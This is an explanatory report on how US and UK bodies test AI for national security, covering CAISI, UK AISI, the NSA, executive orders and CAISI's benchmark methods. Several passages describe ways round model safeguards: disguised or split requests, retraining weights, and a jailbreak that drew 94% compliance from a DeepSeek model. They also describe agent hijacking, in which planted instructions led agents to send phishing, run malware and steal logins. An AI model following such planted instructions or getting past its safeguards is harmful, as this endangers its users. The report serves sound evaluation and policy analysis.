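# What civilian AI institutes test for national security, and who evaluates military uses of AI

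## The two kinds of evaluation and who carries them out

Governments carry out two kinds of national security evaluation of artificial intelligence. They test AI models to learn what an attacker could do with them, such as break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. They also evaluate the AI systems their own soldiers, analysts and commands use, to check whether the systems work reliably and within the law. In the United States and the United Kingdom, civilian institutes inside the departments for commerce and technology do much of the testing for misuse by attackers. Defence and intelligence agencies evaluate the systems they field.

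Both purposes can apply to one product. Suppose a company has finished a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Before its release, government testers use a practice network to measure how far the model could help an attacker get into a system. Months later, an intelligence agency builds the same model into a tool that summarises intercepted messages, and a military headquarters wants to use it to sort surveillance reports and propose targets. The analyst and the targeting officer need to know whether they can rely on the model's output. They can learn very little about that from the practice network results, even if the company has not changed the model since the test.

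### Two questions about one model

The work on the practice network is a capability test, which measures what a model can do or help a person do, regardless of how anyone later uses it. Testers examine the model itself, perhaps with a few general tools such as a web browser or a command line. A deployment evaluation assesses a particular system, with its users, data and procedures, for a particular use. In the intelligence agency's case, the system includes the archive of messages, the software that selects which messages the model processes, the screen layout, and the rule about who checks a summary before it goes into a report. Any of these can go wrong while the model works as it should. For example, if the archive is a day out of date, an accurate summary of it will be out of date too.

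The two kinds of evaluation also involve different users. In a capability test for misuse, which is the use of a model by a person or group to cause harm, the testers imitate an adversary who has time to try many phrasings and loses little if most of the answers are useless. The users in a deployment evaluation are the government's own people, who want the system to work, may be tired or in a hurry, and seldom have the chance to make a hundred attempts and keep the best. A model that solves a problem once in ten tries could therefore worry the defenders of a network, since an attacker can soon find out which piece of code works, but an analyst with ten conflicting summaries has no similarly quick way to tell which is right.

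Failure means nearly opposite things in the two kinds of evaluation. A misuse tester counts it as a failure when a model gives competent help with a harmful task. For someone evaluating a deployed system, the model fails if it gives a wrong answer, leads the user into an unlawful act, or doesn't answer when the user needs it to. If a model refuses to explain how a certain charge penetrates armour, the misuse tester may record a success, but for an army engineer with a legitimate reason to ask, the tool has failed.

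The two kinds of evaluation also inform different decisions. Developers and governments use capability tests when considering whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections. An agency uses a deployment evaluation to decide whether to put a system into service, for which tasks, and how much human checking to require.

### Uplift, elicitation and safeguards

Misuse testers often want to measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's performance on a task over the tools they already had. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) defines uplift more loosely, as the help a model gives beyond the user's existing knowledge. Under the looser definition, a model that reproduces a page of a chemistry textbook gives a novice a lot of uplift, but under the first definition it gives hardly any if the novice already had a search engine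 and access to a library.

FedScoop reported on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the US institute. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on the questions and reported that they were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at about 67%. Scores like these are indirect evidence of uplift. To get direct evidence, researchers need to compare people who attempt a task with the model to people who attempt it without the model.

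Elicitation is the prompting, tools and repeated attempts that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. Testers do this thoroughly because a determined attacker would, and because weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to try to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Testers can measure safeguards separately from capability, since a model may be able to supply a dangerous procedure but refuse to. On DualChem the safeguards looked patchy. Models answered most of the questions they flagged as dual-use, meaning that the answer could serve good or bad ends. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, told FedScoop that researchers would expect more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find this pattern.

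In military use, a decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision, for example by listing possible targets, and leaves the decision to a person. Command and control is the exercise of a commander's authority over forces, together with the staff, communications and software that carry orders down and reports up. A language model can be used in command and control far from any weapon, for instance to condense reports from units in the field, and a mistake there can still affect an order.

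### The civilian institutes

The US institute has had three names in three years. The Biden administration established it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their writing, and by late October the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its May 2026 agreements with developers and its assessments of named models that year use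 the name CAISI.

The center's task does not appear to have changed with its latest name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still gives it the job of leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center is small for this job, and unsettled. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), put its allocation at $10 million a year and reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the center's ties to the White House had also grown closer, and that staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office there.

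CAISI chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. The institute announced it on 20 November 2024 with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*). Members contribute expertise and equipment, and jointly develop test methods and assess risks. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

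The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025. It sits in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* links the new name to chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and says the institute will not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, added that its work would not change, so the renaming is weak evidence of a new direction.

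UK AISI is much larger than CAISI. The Associated Press put CAISI's annual allocation at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The two funding ratios are compatible because Transformer's includes a government loan that brought CAISI's money for the year to about $15 million. Neither institute has direct regulatory powers. Transformer observed that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI's experts, and that a worrying test result changes a model only if someone with the power to change it is persuaded to do so.

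### The defence and intelligence bodies

The main evaluator of military uses of AI is the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Its central AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), dates from December 2021 and became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Its programmes continue under the new name.

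The office exists to get AI into use. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) explains that the Pentagon placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in August 2025, with the stated aim of carrying out a White House directive to drive AI adoption in the department. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* lists the Maven Smart System among the programmes the office supports. Maven brings surveillance data together and helps military staff identify possible targets. It is a decision-support system in the sense given above, and whether it suits a given headquarters is a matter for deployment evaluation. The Pentagon also runs GenAI.mil, a generative AI hub that it opened in December 2025, and plans to add new models to it.

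The armed services and the intelligence agencies have their own AI systems to evaluate, as does the UK Ministry of Defence. The ministry's science organisation, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, also partners with UK AISI to assess the risks of frontier models.

An executive order of June 2026 brought the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, into capability testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a classified process in which the NSA's director both sets the standard for advanced cyber capabilities and determines which models meet it. The government then asks the developers of those models for up to 30 days of access before they release the models to selected partners. The Federation objects that nobody outside the process can catch the director's errors. The order means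 that an intelligence agency now also works on the question of what a model could enable, so the two kinds of evaluation are easier to separate by the questions they address than by the agencies that carry them out.

### What "national security testing" refers to

The civilian institutes focus on misuse, but they also do other work. CAISI evaluates foreign models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and its tasks include looking for backdoors (hidden means of access or control) in adversaries' AI systems. It also works on standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). CAISI comes closest to evaluating systems in use through its agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency. NIST reports that, under this agreement, CAISI supports the evaluation of AI during federal procurement. Government employees will use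 those products, and an evaluator who considered only attackers would miss much of what they need. Still, helping with civilian purchasing is very different from evaluating a targeting system.

When these institutes announce "national security testing", they do not mean testing military systems. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations of the companies' models before and after public release, together with other research. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which helps testers find out what a model is capable of but would be less useful for learning how the finished product behaves when an analyst uses it.

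The word "deployment" causes part of the confusion. In CAISI's vocabulary, a "pre-deployment evaluation" is a capability test done before a company makes its model available to the public. It doesn't necessarily have anything to do with military deployment. The more than 40 evaluations CAISI had completed by May 2026 are not reassurance about the tools on military networks, though a reader could easily take them that way.

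The May 2026 agreements that NIST announced support testing in classified environments, but testers there can still be assessing how useful a general-purpose model would be to an attacker. The scope of the TRAINS taskforce is less clear. When NIST announced it, NIST listed "conventional military capabilities" among the areas for testing without defining them. NIST also gave preventing misuse by adversaries as an aim, so the phrase probably means the help a model could give a hostile force with ordinary weapons and operations, though it could cover more. But NIST gave the taskforce no part in approving the Pentagon's own systems, even though the CDAO and the NSA were among its first members.

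| | Capability test for misuse | Deployment evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators examine | A model, sometimes with general tools | A whole system, including its data, users and procedures |
| Whose use matters | An adversary's | That of one's own analysts, officers and commanders |
| What counts as failure | Dangerous help | Wrong, unlawful or missing help |
| Decision that follows | Release and safeguards | Fielding and conditions of use |
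| Main US bodies | CAISI and the TRAINS taskforce; the NSA for classified cyber tests | The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies |
| Main UK bodies | UK AISI, with defence and security partners | The Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies |

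## What the governing documents assign to each body

In the United States, the division of labour rests on memoranda, executive orders and policy statements that presidents and cabinet secretaries have issued since October 2024, and that their successors can withdraw. In the United Kingdom, it rests on a ministerial statement and a letter. Only one of these documents expressly excluded military and intelligence uses of AI from a civilian institute's responsibilities. President Biden issued it in 2024, and President Trump rescinded it in June 2026.

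### Memorandum 25 and its framework

That document is the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, or Memorandum 25, of 24 October 2024. In it, Biden made the US institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, the developers' main point of contact in government. The institute was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before their public release. Testers would check whether a model could aid offensive cyber operations, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously without human direction, or automate the development of other models that could do these things. Within 180 days, the institute had to try to test at least two models, if companies cooperated.

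The tests could lead to advice but not to a ban. The institute would tell the developer, the national security adviser and other agencies what risks it found and how to reduce them. At least once a year, it would also report to the president on its findings, whether they required action, and how well that action had worked. Companies did not have to submit models or act on the findings.

Biden assigned classified testing to agencies that already held the relevant secrets. The NSA, through its AI Security Center, had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of how much a misused model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department led on nuclear and radiological risks, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile. The department had to finish its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it.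 It would test the model largely as the company supplied it and, where appropriate, after further training to improve its performance.

Plans for classified chemical and biological testing were less advanced. The Energy and Homeland Security departments and the institute had 210 days to draw up a roadmap. It had to include safeguards against anyone mistaking the evaluations for offensive weapons development, which is a risk when a government measures how well a model can help make a nerve agent. Every agency that tested AI systems for safety also had to share its results with the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed, so the institute would hear about classified work it did not lead.

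All these tests concerned what a model could enable. The White House addressed the government's own use of AI in subsection 3.3(d), which states that the institute's responsibilities "do not extend" to evaluating AI systems for potential government use for national security purposes. The agencies considering such a use were responsible for those evaluations, and they remained free to run their own tests, even before a model's release, when deciding whether to buy it. The subsection did not forbid the institute to help an agency that asked.

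The agencies' own duties were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework applied to AI that formed part of a national security system, which is a government information system that handles classified information or supports military or intelligence work. It had its strictest testing rules for "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output would be a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, rights or safety. Before such a use, an agency had to do the following:

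- weigh the expected benefits against the risks, and not use the AI if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks that remained
- check whether the data suited the purpose
- test the system in a realistic context, and not use it if the tests failed to confirm that it would perform as intended
- have someone outside the system's development evaluate it for its planned deployment, as far as practicable
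- train the operators in the system's limits and likely failures.

These elements make up a deployment evaluation, which informs a decision about one system and one use. The agency that wanted the system made that decision, and even the independent reviewer could be the agency's own chief AI officer. Memorandum 25 also required agencies to set up a waiver process.

Some of the framework's rules applied to military operations. An agency could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing throughout the system's life and oversight by trained staff. For autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the White House pointed to the Pentagon's existing policy, Directive 3000.09. A footnote excluded the development of general methods and standards for testing AI from the framework, unless the tests were for a particular agency's application. Much of the civilian institute's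 work was general work of this kind, so the framework and Memorandum 25 put the boundary in roughly the same place.

### CAISI's founding statement and the AI Action Plan

On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden executive order that had called for Memorandum 25, but he left the memorandum in force for more than sixteen months. The exclusion in subsection 3.3(d) therefore still applied when the Commerce Department turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* contains no such exclusion, but it did not need one while the memorandum was in force.

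Lutnick told CAISI to lead "unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may pose risks to national security" and to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He did not define "demonstrable", which may mean risks that testers can show in an experiment. His examples omit system autonomy, which Biden had listed, and the risks to privacy, civil rights and free expression that the institute was to cover under Memorandum 25. But "such as" leaves the list open, so CAISI could still take up other risks.

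The word "unclassified" describes the evaluations that CAISI leads, and does not bar CAISI from taking part in classified ones. In the same statement, the Commerce Department told CAISI to coordinate with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others in developing evaluation methods and conducting evaluations. That instruction does not mention classification. The agreements with developers that NIST announced in May 2026 support testing in classified environments, which goes further than the founding statement but does not contradict it.

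A Commerce Secretary has authority over the Commerce Department but not the Pentagon. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, covers both, but it recommends actions rather than ordering them. It recommends that CAISI lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, working with the developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyber risks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The White House reasoned that because the United States was ahead in AI, the risks in American models would probably show what foreign adversaries would soon have.

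The plan does not name a separate leader for nuclear testing. Memorandum 25, which was still in force, gave that job to the Energy Department, and this arrangement could fit within CAISI's "collaboration" with expert agencies.

*America's AI Action Plan* gives CAISI a supporting role for the AI systems that agencies themselves use. NIST, including CAISI, publishes guidelines that agencies use to evaluate AI for their own missions and for compliance with the law. The Pentagon leads work on its own frameworks and toolkits for responsible and generative AI, in collaboration with NIST and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. That office leads the writing of an AI assurance standard for the intelligence agencies, in consultation with the Pentagon and CAISI. The plan also calls for the Pentagon to set up a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, beginning with a study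 of what it would need.

The consultation on the intelligence standard comes closer than any other provision in these US texts to giving CAISI a role in evaluating intelligence systems. CAISI could influence the tests an agency runs on, for example, a tool for summarising intercepted messages, but the agency would still run the tests and decide whether to accept the tool.

### Executive Order 14409

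On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which moved part of the capability testing towards the Pentagon. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, 60 days to produce a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They had the same deadline to produce a voluntary framework for dealing with the companies that develop such models. The NSA director determines which models qualify.

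The order gives the Commerce Department only a small role. The three lead bodies consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST, while they design the process and the framework. When making a determination, the NSA director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of CISA and other Pentagon representatives, but not the Commerce Department. The order does not mention CAISI. It allows the NSA and its partners to share their assessments with developers directly, whereas under Memorandum 25 the institute was the main channel for telling a developer that any agency had found its model could significantly harm public safety.

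The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. The order does not address biological, chemical or nuclear testing, so it leaves unchanged CAISI's role as the lead for unclassified biosecurity and chemical weapons tests.

Once the NSA director designates a model, its developer can give the government early access for up to 30 days and help choose the trusted partners that get access next. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences. The White House expressly ruled out using this part of the order to create a compulsory system of licences or permits. The designation also does not indicate whether a model is suitable for government work.

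According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the arrangement could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to reveal the risks. The order also leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking will have and which organisations should do the technical work. CAISI has no stated part in running the benchmark, though it has experience of testing models.

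Besides its voluntary approach, the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Other companies may consider this when they decide whether to show the government a model early.

Officials said on 3 August 2026 that they had finalised the voluntary framework, but did not publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The testing metrics were also secret, according to Wang's (2026) *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the document was still unpublished in September. The agencies may have given CAISI a larger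 role in the framework than the order requires, but outsiders cannot check this.

### Memorandum 11

Three days after the order, on 5 June 2026, Trump replaced the rules for the government's own use of AI. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), or National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It calls on them to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". It requires them to ensure that every AI technology they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and operates within the law.

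The memorandum defines a reliable system as one that performs as required, without failure, under given conditions, and a robust system as one that maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a set of objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. Agencies must use testing, evaluation, validation and verification to support these assurances. They must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade a system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

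Trump divided the work of turning these requirements into rules and methods among several officials:

| Task in Memorandum 11 | Who leads it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, and the White House budget director | 3 September 2026 |
| Update to Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | The Secretary of War | 3 September 2026 |
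| Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, with baseline security practices | The Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War and the NSA director | 3 October 2026 |
| Standard methods for test, evaluation, verification and validation | The Secretary of War, through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October 2026 |

The president's science and technology assistant and the National Cyber Director review the test methods before any are published. A separate roadmap for computing resources should include a test range for national security uses of AI, if the money is available. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for protecting civil liberties and privacy when their organisations use AI, and the White House did not create an outside body to approve their systems.

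None of these tasks goes to the Commerce Department. Trump addressed the memorandum to fifteen officials, but not to the Commerce Secretary, whom Biden had included in Memorandum 25. That omission is weak evidence on its own, because the NSA director is not an addressee either and still receives several tasks. The stronger evidence is that the text gives no role to the Commerce Department, NIST or CAISI, not even the consulting role on assurance that CAISI had in the Action Plan. CAISI might still count as part of the "national security enterprise", which is defined to include agencies that "otherwise serve a national security role". The general policy would then cover CAISI without assigning it any tasks.

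In section 3(f) of the memorandum, Trump also rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". He did not name the 2024 framework, but the phrase almost certainly includes it because the Biden White House wrote it to carry out Memorandum 25. The rescission also ended the express exclusion in subsection 3.3(d), but removing that limit did not give CAISI responsibility for evaluating military systems.

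The rescission also removed two instructions on capability testing. Memorandum 25 had required agencies to send CAISI their test results within 30 days and had assigned the Energy Department to lead nuclear and radiological testing. Neither of the June documents replaces these instructions in its public text. The department may well continue the tests under its other powers, and the classified annex that Trump promised could contain new instructions.

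### The NSA's role in both kinds of evaluation

The NSA has been involved in both kinds of evaluation since June 2026. Its director designates covered frontier models under the executive order and, under Memorandum 11, helps write the methods for testing AI that the military and intelligence agencies adopt.

The overlap began before 2026. Memorandum 25 required the NSA to test how models could be used in cyberattacks. It also required the NSA's director, as National Manager for national security systems, to issue minimum cybersecurity guidance for the AI in those systems. The June documents increased his authority in both areas. He now makes a formal determination about a model, where previously the agency measured a risk. His work on deployed systems now extends beyond cybersecurity to test methods in general.

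Neither role gives the NSA authority to approve a particular military system. If a headquarters wanted to use a model to sort surveillance reports, its evaluators could apply methods the NSA helped write, but the headquarters or its superiors would decide whether to use the model.

One practical reason to involve the NSA in both kinds of evaluation is that testers who have watched a model break into practice networks know which permissions would be dangerous to give it on a military network. But a mistaken assumption at the NSA could then affect both. The test methods, like the cyber benchmark, may stay secret, since the memorandum provides for their publication only "where appropriate".

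### The UK statement and letter

The British government set out UK AISI's remit in two documents dated 24 February 2025. In a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) described the institute's subject as serious AI risks with security implications, and gave the same examples of misuse as the announcement of its new name. He also wanted the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not they were openly available. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office.

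Neither document ties the tests to a particular decision. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would build up scientific evidence to help policymakers keep the country safe. The institute has no threshold to apply and no category of models to designate, unlike the NSA director under the US order.

Both documents mention the institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The letter describes their joint work more specifically, as assessing "the dual-use scientific capabilities of advanced AI", which is capability testing. The Ministry of Defence's scientists contribute to the institute's work, but Kyle did not mention the institute helping to evaluate the ministry's systems.

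Kyle explained which programmes in his department dealt with bias and freedom of speech, which the institute would not focus on, but he gave no similar explanation for military AI. One passage in the statement could be read more broadly, where he warned that AI models themselves, as well as malicious users, might pose risks that the country could not ignore as it deployed AI across its economy, society and critical infrastructure. That gives the institute a reason to study how models behave once they are in use, but it does not require the institute to check targeting systems.

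### Exclusions, omissions and proposed laws

An express exclusion and an omission have different practical effects. If the US Army had asked the civilian institute in 2025 to help evaluate a tool for summarising reports, the institute's staff could have cited Memorandum 25 and replied that this was the Army's responsibility. Since June 2026 they have had no such text to cite, and the Army and CAISI could probably arrange the help by agreement, if CAISI had the staff and money. CAISI already helps the General Services Administration with civilian procurement under a similar agreement.

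| Document | What it expressly rules out or sets aside | What it leaves unassigned |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum 25 (rescinded) | Institute responsibility for evaluating AI for government national security use | Any outside approval of agencies' systems |
| CAISI founding statement | Nothing on military systems | Evaluation of the government's own AI |
| AI Action Plan | Nothing on military systems | Any CAISI role in testing a particular military system |
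| Executive Order 14409 | Compulsory licensing of models | Biological, chemical and nuclear testing; fitness for government use |
| Memorandum 11 | Nothing on civilian institutes | Any task for the Commerce Department or CAISI |
| UK statement and letter | A focus on bias or freedom of speech | Evaluation of the Ministry of Defence's systems |

Congress could define CAISI's remit in law. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that the center still lacked permanent legal standing and that none of the draft legislation to provide it had passed. Other proposals concern the testing itself. In July the Congressional Research Service listed the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence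 Act of 2026, which covers security testing of frontier models. The Service's summary of the two proposals does not mention evaluating military systems.

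## How CAISI and the TRAINS taskforce test a model

CAISI has no power to demand an unreleased model, so it depends on voluntary agreements with developers. The institute announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

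### Access to the model

The agreements cover testing before and after a model's public release. NIST wants them to encourage voluntary product improvements and to show the government what AI can do and where international competition stands. CAISI's published evaluations cover both subjects, looking for dangerous abilities and ranking Chinese models against American ones. Some of CAISI's other evaluations tested advanced models that the developers had still not released by May 2026, so outsiders could not have repeated those tests.

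CAISI needs no agreement with the developer to test an open-weight model. The model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are public, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. In April 2026, CAISI ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud-based processors, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Running its own copy also lets a tester keep the test questions from the developer, who might otherwise train later models on them.

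### Why testers want a model without safeguards

Under the agreements, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. If the public version refused 95 of 100 questions about making a nerve agent, testers would learn that its safeguards work against those phrasings, but not whether the model could have answered correctly. They need to know this because an attacker might get past the safeguards.

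Attackers can get around a model's refusals by disguising a request, splitting it into harmless-looking parts, or, if they obtain the weights, retraining the model until it stops refusing. Disguise alone can be enough. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models examined, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of prompting a model to ignore its safeguards. The American models in the comparison responded to 8%. A tester who judged the models' knowledge from those responses alone would have badly underestimated the American ones.

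Testers can then repeat the exercise with the safeguards in place. The first result indicates how much harm is possible if the safeguards fail, and the second indicates how hard it is to make them fail. A developer might delay a release after a bad result on the first test, or improve the filters after a bad result on the second.

### Tasks and elicitation

CAISI tests cyber capabilities partly with "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program or network and retrieve a hidden string of text to prove it got in. The test is easy to score because the model either finds the string or doesn't. CAISI built one of its benchmarks, CTF-Archive-Diamond, from 285 difficult challenges on a training platform that Arizona State University developed.

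For these challenges, the model has to act as well as answer questions. CAISI connects it to a simple agent program, which lets the model choose an action, such as running a command, read the result and choose the next action. This repeats until the model succeeds or uses up its budget. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, the budget for each cyber challenge was one million tokens, which are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Different kinds of token were weighted differently in that total.

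A fixed budget and a standard agent make it fair to compare models, but they are not ideal for estimating what an attacker could do, because an attacker can spend more, build a better agent and try again after each failure. NIST noted that CAISI's scores on a well-known software engineering benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and token budgets. CAISI's published cyber scores are therefore better read as a minimum than as a maximum for what an attacker could get out of a model.

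CAISI has worked with Scale AI on chemistry under a research agreement announced in February 2025. According to FedScoop, Scale asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, but their benchmark, DualChem, uses realistic questions whose purpose is ambiguous. For example, a question might concern how to synthesise a protein through a process that could produce either a useful material or a dangerous one. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them.

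Scale keeps the DualChem questions private. Max Fenkell, who runs its government relations, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on familiar questions without being equally good at the subject. Secrecy helps prevent this but makes it harder for other chemists to check whether the questions are good or the expected answers are right.

### Other agencies and feedback to the developer

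Evaluators from other agencies can take part in CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce. The taskforce's first members included the Pentagon's AI office, the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. They agreed to run joint red-teaming exercises, in which testers imitate an adversary. CAISI's small staff could not supply this range of knowledge on its own. A computer scientist can check whether a model has found a hidden string, but it takes a biologist, and perhaps a laboratory, to judge whether the model's advice on growing a virus would work.

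Some of that knowledge is secret, which is one reason the agreements support testing in classified environments. If an NSA evaluator tested whether a model could find a software flaw that only the NSA knew about, typing the details into a company's public service would reveal the flaw, so the evaluator would need to run the model on a computer the government controls.

After testing a model, CAISI can tell the developer what it found, and the developer decides what to change. Classification complicates this step too, because a company's engineers may not have security clearances. In that case, CAISI could warn them about a type of answer without telling them which details made it dangerous.

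There is little public evidence that CAISI's feedback changes models. Transformer compared the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and those Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models. Both companies' documents list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. The comparison may understate CAISI's contribution, because a developer would leave classified findings out of a public document. But Transformer also reported that CAISI appeared to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced it offline, and that the evaluation seemed to have little influence on the decision.

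### The published evaluations of Chinese models

Between September 2025 and May 2026, CAISI published three evaluations of Chinese models that show its methods in detail. Each combines several kinds of measurement. CAISI's public work also includes a joint exercise with UK AISI, according to NIST.

| Evaluation | Capability | Security weaknesses | Political content | Competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
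| Three DeepSeek models (September 2025) | Tasks including cyber and software engineering | Hijacking and jailbreaking | Chinese Communist Party narratives | Gap with four US models, cost, downloads |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | Eight benchmarks in cyber, software, science and mathematics | None reported | Censorship in four languages | Gap with US models, downloads |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | Nine benchmarks in cyber, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics | None reported | None reported | Months behind the US frontier, cost |

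In the first evaluation, CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies. The gap between the best American model and the best DeepSeek model was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.

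The same evaluation included a test of agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads while working for its user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole the user's login details. The test measures a risk to the user, unlike misuse tests, in which the user is the attacker. An agency considering giving an agent access to its files would therefore learn more from the hijacking result than from the cyber scores, although CAISI did not test any agency's system.

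NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* described the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the most capable from China at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On the cyber benchmark CVE-Bench, Kimi solved 50.5% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 36.7%, but on Cybench, another cyber benchmark, both solved 40%. GPT-5 solved 65.6% on CVE-Bench and 73.5% on Cybench. Because results can differ this much between two tests of the same domain, a single cyber score is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is.

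By the time of the third evaluation, CAISI was expressing the gap between countries in months. It concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. To get that figure, CAISI first had to combine scores from benchmarks of different difficulty. It used a technique inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for comparing students who sit exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

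pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

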